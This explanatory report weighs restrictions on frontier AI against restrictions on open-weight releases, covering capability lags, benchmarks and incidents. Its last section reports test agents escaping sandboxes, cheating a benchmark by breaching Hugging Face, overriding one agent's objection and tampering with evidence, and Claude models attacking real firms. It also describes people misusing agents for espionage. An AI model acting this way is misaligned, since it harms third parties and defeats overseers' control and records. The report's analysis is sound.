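# Frontier AI or Widely Available AI: Which Should Safety Policy Restrict to Prevent Cyberattacks and Engineered Pathogens?

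## What are the two policies, and why do people disagree about them?

Artificial intelligence can help people break into computer systems, and it may also help them make dangerous viruses or bacteria. Cyberattacks and engineered pathogens are the kinds of misuse that come up most often when governments and AI companies discuss limits on the technology. Most of that discussion is about two policies, slowing the development of the most capable AI models and stopping developers from publishing certain models in a form that anyone can download. The policies apply to different models and at different stages, but their supporters tend to cite the same two dangers.

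### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During *training*, a developer runs huge quantities of text, code or images through the model while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. A further round, called post-training, teaches the model particular skills and which requests to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

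Films offer a fair comparison. A streaming service can see who watches a film, close an account, swap in a different cut or withdraw the title tomorrow. Someone with the film saved on a laptop can watch it offline, re-edit it and pass it on, and the studio will never know. A *closed model* is like the streamed film: it runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, so the developer can monitor use and cut people off. An *open-weight model* is like the saved file. Anyone can download its weights, run them and modify them. (People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers keep the training data and code to themselves.)

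According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who publishes a model gives up the ability to monitor its use, set rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. Anyone with a copy can remove the refusal training and redistribute the result. Hosting websites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues note deters many casual users, but a motivated person will find another copy.

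Some AI models that anyone can download are too large to run on a home computer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Users without that hardware have to rent it or use a smaller model.

### Capability and availability

A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at a given date, whether or not it has been released. The term refers only to capability, but the best models are usually closed, so writers easily confuse "frontier" with "closed", which muddles the argument.

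Kimi K3 shows why "frontier" and "widely available" should be kept distinct. In the results published in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), it trails two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance, but beats two others, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on most tests. Whether it is a frontier model depends on how close to the best models it has to be, but it is certainly very capable and downloadable. Flamingo, a Google model from 2022, is neither frontier nor widely available. Later systems surpassed it long ago, and outsiders still cannot use it.

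A *widely diffused model* is one that many people can use without effective supervision. Most are open-weight, and most are less capable than frontier models. They include large general models and small specialised ones, such as those a firm has adapted for legal drafting or medical note-taking.

A model can also do better or worse on one dangerous task than its overall rank suggests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test of practical laboratory know-how relevant to biological weapons, on which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's closed frontier model in August 2025. In hacking, the gap between open and closed models varies by skill, according to Z.ai's own figures in the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company's open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding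 known software flaws, against 83.8% for Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed models. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, roughly half as many as the two closed models, which solved 247 and 293.

### Where each policy acts

A developer generally trains a model, then uses it internally, then offers it to customers through its own servers. It may then publish the weights, after which other people modify the model.

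A *frontier restriction* acts at the first two steps. It is a rule or agreement that slows, stops or places conditions on the training or internal use of the most capable models. Its supporters usually call this "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as governing when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The definition includes internal use because developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so even an unreleased model can speed up progress at the frontier.

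A *release restriction* delays, conditions or forbids publishing a model's weights, but doesn't restrict training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. *MAIAM* would permanently bar systems in its top tier from becoming open-weight but leave lower tiers unrestricted. A developer can also delay a release voluntarily, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

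People confuse other measures with these two policies. When Anthropic finished a model with exceptional hacking ability in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software. This limited who could use a closed model, but it didn't slow training or stop a release of weights, since none was planned. Some US officials have also reportedly considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic objected in its July 2026 statement on open weights that such a ban would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. That seems right, since the ban would restrict lawful users while leaving the weights available to attackers.

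Training and release are also harder to separate than the sequence suggests, because training can continue after release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. Outsiders with enough money and skill can also train published weights further, so a safety verdict on release day may not hold for long. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that comparing a model with its rivals at release does not settle how much harm the release could eventually cause.

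### The events of 2026

Both policies were under discussion before 2026, but a handful of events that year gave the dispute its present shape.

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model it reserved for defenders, and warns in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such abilities will soon spread.
- 16 June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, rates as probably the most capable open-weight model at that date.
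- 16 July: Moonshot AI announces Kimi K3, whose weights follow on 27 July, as reported by Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.
- 24 July: Microsoft and other technology companies publish an open letter against restricting open weights.
- 14 August: Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
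- September: Amodei calls for slowing the frontier.
- November: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation to do it.

### Who wants what

People who want to slow frontier AI development think capabilities are advancing faster than the work of making models safe, and they want rules that let this work catch up. People who want to restrict releases think the most capable models should not be downloadable, because nobody can recall a file once it is published. A third group, most clearly represented by Anthropic, wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) would prohibit neither frontier development nor downloadable releases, and argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

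Some people hold more than one of these positions. Amodei holds the first and the third, and opposes a general pause. The first also has support among employees of frontier AI companies. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 who signed a letter of 28 July asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

Few people openly advocate the second position. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked who was leading the campaign against open weights and answered that "nobody's admitted to it". Alexander says most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have acknowledged that restricting open-weight releases of frontier models is one of the strongest safeguards available, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling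 Taxonomy* finds no clear mechanism for acting on this.

Mandatory testing could in effect restrict the release of open-weight models. If a closed model does badly on a test, its developer can add monitoring or check who the customers are. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on these measures once the weights are out, so a bad result may decide whether they are released at all. Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Both statements can be true, but a supporter of open weights might worry that the second leaves room to restrict models that do have dangerous capabilities.

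### Three different risks

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different dangers in mind. They conflate at least three, and the two policies differ in how well they address each one.

The most familiar danger is misuse by people, such as criminals who want to break into a company or a terrorist who wants to make a pathogen. A release restriction addresses this directly, because a person running a downloaded model is not monitored and can remove its refusals. But it binds only developers within reach of the law, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's July speech called for both encouraging open source and "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. A frontier restriction addresses misuse indirectly, by delaying new abilities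 that people could steal, copy or leak. It does nothing about models already published, and it helps with the next ones only if the developers behind the frontier slow down too. People can also misuse models whose weights are not public. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards on leading models at a high rate.

Models can also act against their instructions without any ill-intentioned human involved. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to try to cheat on a benchmark. The models were in OpenAI's own testing, so a rule about publishing weights would not have applied to them. The incident therefore did not test Amodei's argument that open-weight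 models are hard to control, although Axios presented it that way. A frontier restriction could apply in such cases, because this sort of behaviour can appear before any release. Release restrictions matter here mainly for correcting faults afterwards. A developer can correct a faulty closed model for every user at once, whereas copies of a faulty open-weight model stay faulty until each owner updates them.

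Amodei bases the argument of his September essay mostly on this second risk. He mentions cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers of AI, but the two developments that changed his mind were AI's growing role in building its own successors and the Hugging Face breach.

The third danger is misuse by states, which Amodei ranks above misuse by individuals. A government can train a model in secret and give it to its army or security services, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. A frontier restriction in one country also doesn't apply to others, and could give a rival the lead. Amodei therefore prefers to counter this danger by controlling exports of advanced chips and cracking down on industrial-scale *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI Futures Project is more hopeful about one country acting alone, and argues that a slowdown in the United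 States would slow China too. States might also steal a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Why agreement on the risks would not settle it

People who care only about criminals with downloaded models can still disagree about the baseline for judging a release. The usual measure is *marginal risk*, which is how much danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Publishing a model that only matches what is cheaply available elsewhere adds very little marginal risk. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a substantial one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that most evaluations still don't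 compare releases against a baseline systematically, so the two sides are often arguing about a quantity that nobody has measured.

They may also disagree about whether wide access favours attackers or defenders. Microsoft and its co-signatories say that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to analyse the logs of the July breach after closed frontier models refused on security grounds. Anthropic doubts that the same holds in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to produce and distribute.

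People also disagree about when to act. Alexander expects AI-assisted hacking to cause smaller disasters first, and governments to act after them. Alexander therefore prefers to save political effort for the danger of AI systems seizing control, which might come without warning. But Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible.

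Commercial interests contribute to the disagreement. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign the July letter. But Google and OpenAI signed it, even though they also offer mostly closed models. Buyers of AI also care about price. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was still arguing in Washington for access to these models, partly on the grounds that they make AI cheaper.

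## How far behind the frontier are the models anyone can download?

In 2026 the best open-weight models could do roughly what the best closed models had done four to seven months earlier. British and American government testers and the research group Epoch AI all estimated a lag in that range. They disagree on some points that matter for policy, such as whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability.

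The *capability lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During this time, defenders can see what downloadable models will probably be able to do soon, and those with access to the best closed models can use them to prepare.

### Working out a lag

An open-weight model's lag can be measured by finding when a closed model first scored at least as high on the same test. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number for general ability. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5 scored slightly lower in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

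That answer is fragile. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points less, GPT-5 would have been the match and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error for the model is a good deal wider than two points, running from 148.4 to 159.3. (The margins for rival models lean upwards in the same way, so the comparison is probably firmer than this range suggests.)

The choice of test matters at least as much. Suppose a company releases closed models in January, April and July. They score 80%, 89% and 90% on a science exam, and 10%, 25% and 50% on a test of building cyberattacks. In August another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 90% on the exam and 10% on the attack test. It is one month behind on the exam and seven months behind on the attack test.

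Real models show the same pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent, for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and three closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
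| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacking flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. The gap on the science questions is small, but all four models score close to the maximum on that test, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

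### The estimates

Epoch AI tracks both general and hacking ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses its general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of that index built from hacking tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026 and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that December.

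| Source | Published | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
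| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

CAISI and AISI's December post both name the closed model that each open model resembles, so the lags in those rows are the time between the two models' release dates. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability.

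AISI's July estimate is based on two kinds of test. The simpler kind is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest are meant for technically minded people with little security experience, while the eight hardest typically need an expert with ten years' experience. Every model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

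The harder kind is a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it has trouble keeping a long plan going. The ranges also had no defenders.

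CAISI uses a statistical method from school and psychological testing called item response theory. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. For general ability, these results cover 35 models on 15 benchmarks. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves the same task about 91% of the time. This method improves on a plain average because it accounts for how hard each task is and can score a model that has not been tested on every benchmark.

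Barry's index for Epoch AI also combines several benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an earlier version that drew on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds *exploits*, or working attacks on known flaws.

Another way to measure the gap is by how long people need for the tasks that models can do. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* summarises a study in which ten security professionals helped estimate how long hacking tasks take. The best models at the time had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. By this measure, GLM-5, an older open-weight model from Z.ai, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The similar result from such a different method is reassuring.

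### Why they differ

The sources disagree on whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Epoch AI found the opposite, with a lag of four months in general ability and six to seven in hacking. Both could be right, since they used different tests on different models. CAISI's general score includes PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. Epoch AI's cyber index leans towards exploits, where GLM-5.3 was still well behind closed models. I wouldn't expect a longer lag to be unique to hacking in any case, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

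Public tests can overstate a model's ability because their questions may end up in its training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) similarly credited the model, on first impressions, with matching Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. But on PortBench, an unpublished test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8, and CAISI put it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

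The measured lag also depends on when testers measure it and which release date they use. An open-weight model's lag is smallest on the day it is released, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Comparing release dates therefore gives the lowest figure. Testers can also count from a model's announcement or from the day its weights appear. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so its lag behind Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is four months by the first date and five by the second.

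All this makes it hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, then 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and reported in December that the gap had "broadly held". Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly, from three months to four. The evidence supports a lag of several months that has probably shrunk for hacking since 2025, but it doesn't show the lag falling steadily towards zero.

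Even if the lag stays constant, downloadable models will keep getting more capable. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range in every completed run. That range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in. If the lag holds, open-weight models will do the same during 2027. But AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict how quickly open-weight models would repeat the largest jumps.

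### The models that comparisons miss

Public comparisons date an ability from the release or announcement of a closed model, but the developer has the model before then. Epoch AI's newsletter on Mythos distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the stronger version that defenders received on 7 April. The early version was already very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.5 until 23 April. Measuring how far downloadable models lag behind that level of ability from GPT-5.5's release would therefore understate the gap.

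Restricted models can widen the gap considerably. Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview, a restricted model, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In CAISI's ExploitBench results, GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 36 points and GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the table, by 19, so leaving out the restricted model would cut the gap almost in half.

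The comparison omits some unreleased models. For example, Epoch AI's data for May 2026 list a Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. Outsiders don't know how many such models exist or how good they are, so the published lags are best read as minimum estimates of how far ahead the leading companies are. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, which partly offsets this underestimate.

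However, a model that nobody outside its developer can use does little to help defenders. Their time to prepare starts when they get access and ends when someone publishes comparable weights. For Mythos Preview, that period was short. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, describes GLM-5.3 as having similarly strong abilities, and its weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Barry's index gives a longer lag for the same model, possibly because Anthropic assessed whether GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, whereas the index measures its performance across many tests.

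### Why the followers keep up

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that closed developers often adopt techniques from open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems inform open research. Some followers also use distillation, and they don't always need to start from scratch. *GLM-5.3* reused GLM-5.2's base model and came out only two months after GLM-5.2.

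Training is also becoming more efficient. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computation to train as GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why such gains generally don't let smaller developers overtake the leaders. Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls tenfold in a year. A developer with $100 million can now build a model that would have cost $1 billion a year ago. But a developer with $1 billion can use the same methods to build one that would have cost $10 billion. More people can therefore reach any given level, but the biggest spenders still reach each new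 level first.

Models also get cheaper to use. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as a thousandfold.

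Part of the saving comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on tests of knowledge, a general index, and a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

### What it takes to run one

The largest open-weight models are too big for a single consumer graphics card. Stored at one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. A top consumer card has about 32 gigabytes, so holding the model would take nearly 90 of them. Users can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 with half the usual precision and found no significant loss of performance, but it still ran the model on rented data-centre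 chips.

Paying a company to run the model instead is cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a cyber range, using 100 million *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write), cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. However, V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones, and repeated attempts don't help much if a model lacks the skill for the next step.

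Those prices are for a service whose operator can see the requests and close the account. Someone who wants to be sure of avoiding that monitoring has to run a private copy, on rented servers or their own. Z.ai and the research organisation Concordia AI argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that because running the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Those requirements could plausibly stop a lone amateur, but they are less likely to stop a criminal group, which can rent servers by the hour and needs only one member who knows how to set up the model.

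The barrier also falls with time. If the consumer-hardware estimate applied to hacking, an ability that needs a data centre today would run on a good home computer about a year after a frontier model first had it. It is uncertain whether the estimate does apply, because none of the tests behind it involved a long cyberattack. The answer may also differ between finding flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI reports a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But as of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had much room to improve, so nobody could measure a lag in that skill.

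## Which cyber incidents have been traced to which class of model?

Most of the AI-assisted cyberattacks that investigators have publicly traced to a particular model involved closed models. This is limited evidence that attackers use closed models more often, because those attacks are easier to trace. A company that runs a closed model can read an attacker's instructions in its own records, but nobody keeps such records when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

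The documented incidents fall into three groups. In the first, people used closed models to attack others. In the second, frontier models broke into real systems during tests, although nobody had told them to. The third involves open-weight models and has the least evidence.

### People misusing closed models

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which investigates abuse of its Claude models and publishes some of its findings. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Claude Code is a programming *agent*, meaning that it works through a task by itself, running commands and reacting to the results. According to BrainAI Pro's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025), the attacker hit 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency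 services and government bodies, and the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Security researchers call this style of attack "vibe hacking". The attacker sets a general goal, and the AI studies the target, then writes and runs code until it succeeds.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*, the group aimed Claude Code at about 30 targets worldwide and used it to exploit weaknesses, collect passwords and extract data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The people involved may have mattered more than that share suggests, because choosing a target may take only one decision, while searching its network can take thousands of commands. AI CERTs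 reports that some researchers urge caution because the account has had little independent validation.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much wider range of attackers. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempted biological misuse as well as hacking. One espionage operation, which Anthropic considers consistent with the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The operation also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

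Criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Anthropic suspects them of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. In another attack, they collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

Small groups and individuals also achieved a lot. A team that included two Chinese undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist used stolen access keys to attack European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

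All these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Restricted access may also partly explain the finding, since only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. The attackers misused closed models that anyone could pay for, some of them a step below the frontier. A release restriction doesn't apply to such models, and a frontier restriction would have affected them only if it had come into force before Anthropic trained them.

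The compromise of more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls is harder to attribute to one class of model. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker used AI to plan, manage and carry out the campaign, which reached 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's security researchers found that the attacker got in because the firewalls' owners had misconfigured them, not by exploiting a software flaw. Once inside, the attacker stole password databases and tried to infect backup systems. Amazon didn't name the AI models, but files that the attacker left on an exposed server reportedly pointed to both Claude, which is closed, and DeepSeek, which is open-weight.

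### Frontier models attacking real systems during tests

The best-documented incident is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each task requires the model to attack a piece of software and retrieve hidden data called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents worked on these tasks, each in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no open connection to the internet. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that it applies to public models to measure what the models could do without them.

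OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to agents that kept trying tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

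From 11 to 13 July, the agents used those credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

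Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. The investigators conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that program, while OpenAI gives more weight to agents searching for solutions to their tasks. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

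No person directed any of this. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused, but another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

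The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had also tampered with the evidence so that it showed a different command from the one the agent ran. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler tampering.

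There is much less doubt that the models were OpenAI's, because its records match Hugging Face's. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach, and had found one of OpenAI's server addresses during its own investigation.

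TechNode's *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called this the first publicly disclosed case of an AI model autonomously carrying out a real cyberattack, though it wasn't the first to happen. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In each test, Claude was instructed to find a flag in a simulated network and told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm supplying the test environment had left the connection open.

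The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Early in the run it considered whether it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation.
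- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models' goals were not the main problem. That description is reasonable for the two models that believed they were in a simulation, but less so for Opus 4.7. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

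Other tests have gone wrong in similar ways. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

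### Incidents involving open-weight models

Kimi K3 also escaped a sandbox. RANE's *China Moonshot AI escapes sandbox during testing* (2026) attributes the test to Frontier Security, an American organisation that announced the escape on 5 August. The model found a network misconfiguration in sandbox software from Britain's AISI and used it to reach the internet. The software's origin may be why OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) places the test in Britain. According to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, the model then looked up the answer to its task on GitHub but didn't hack into any third party.

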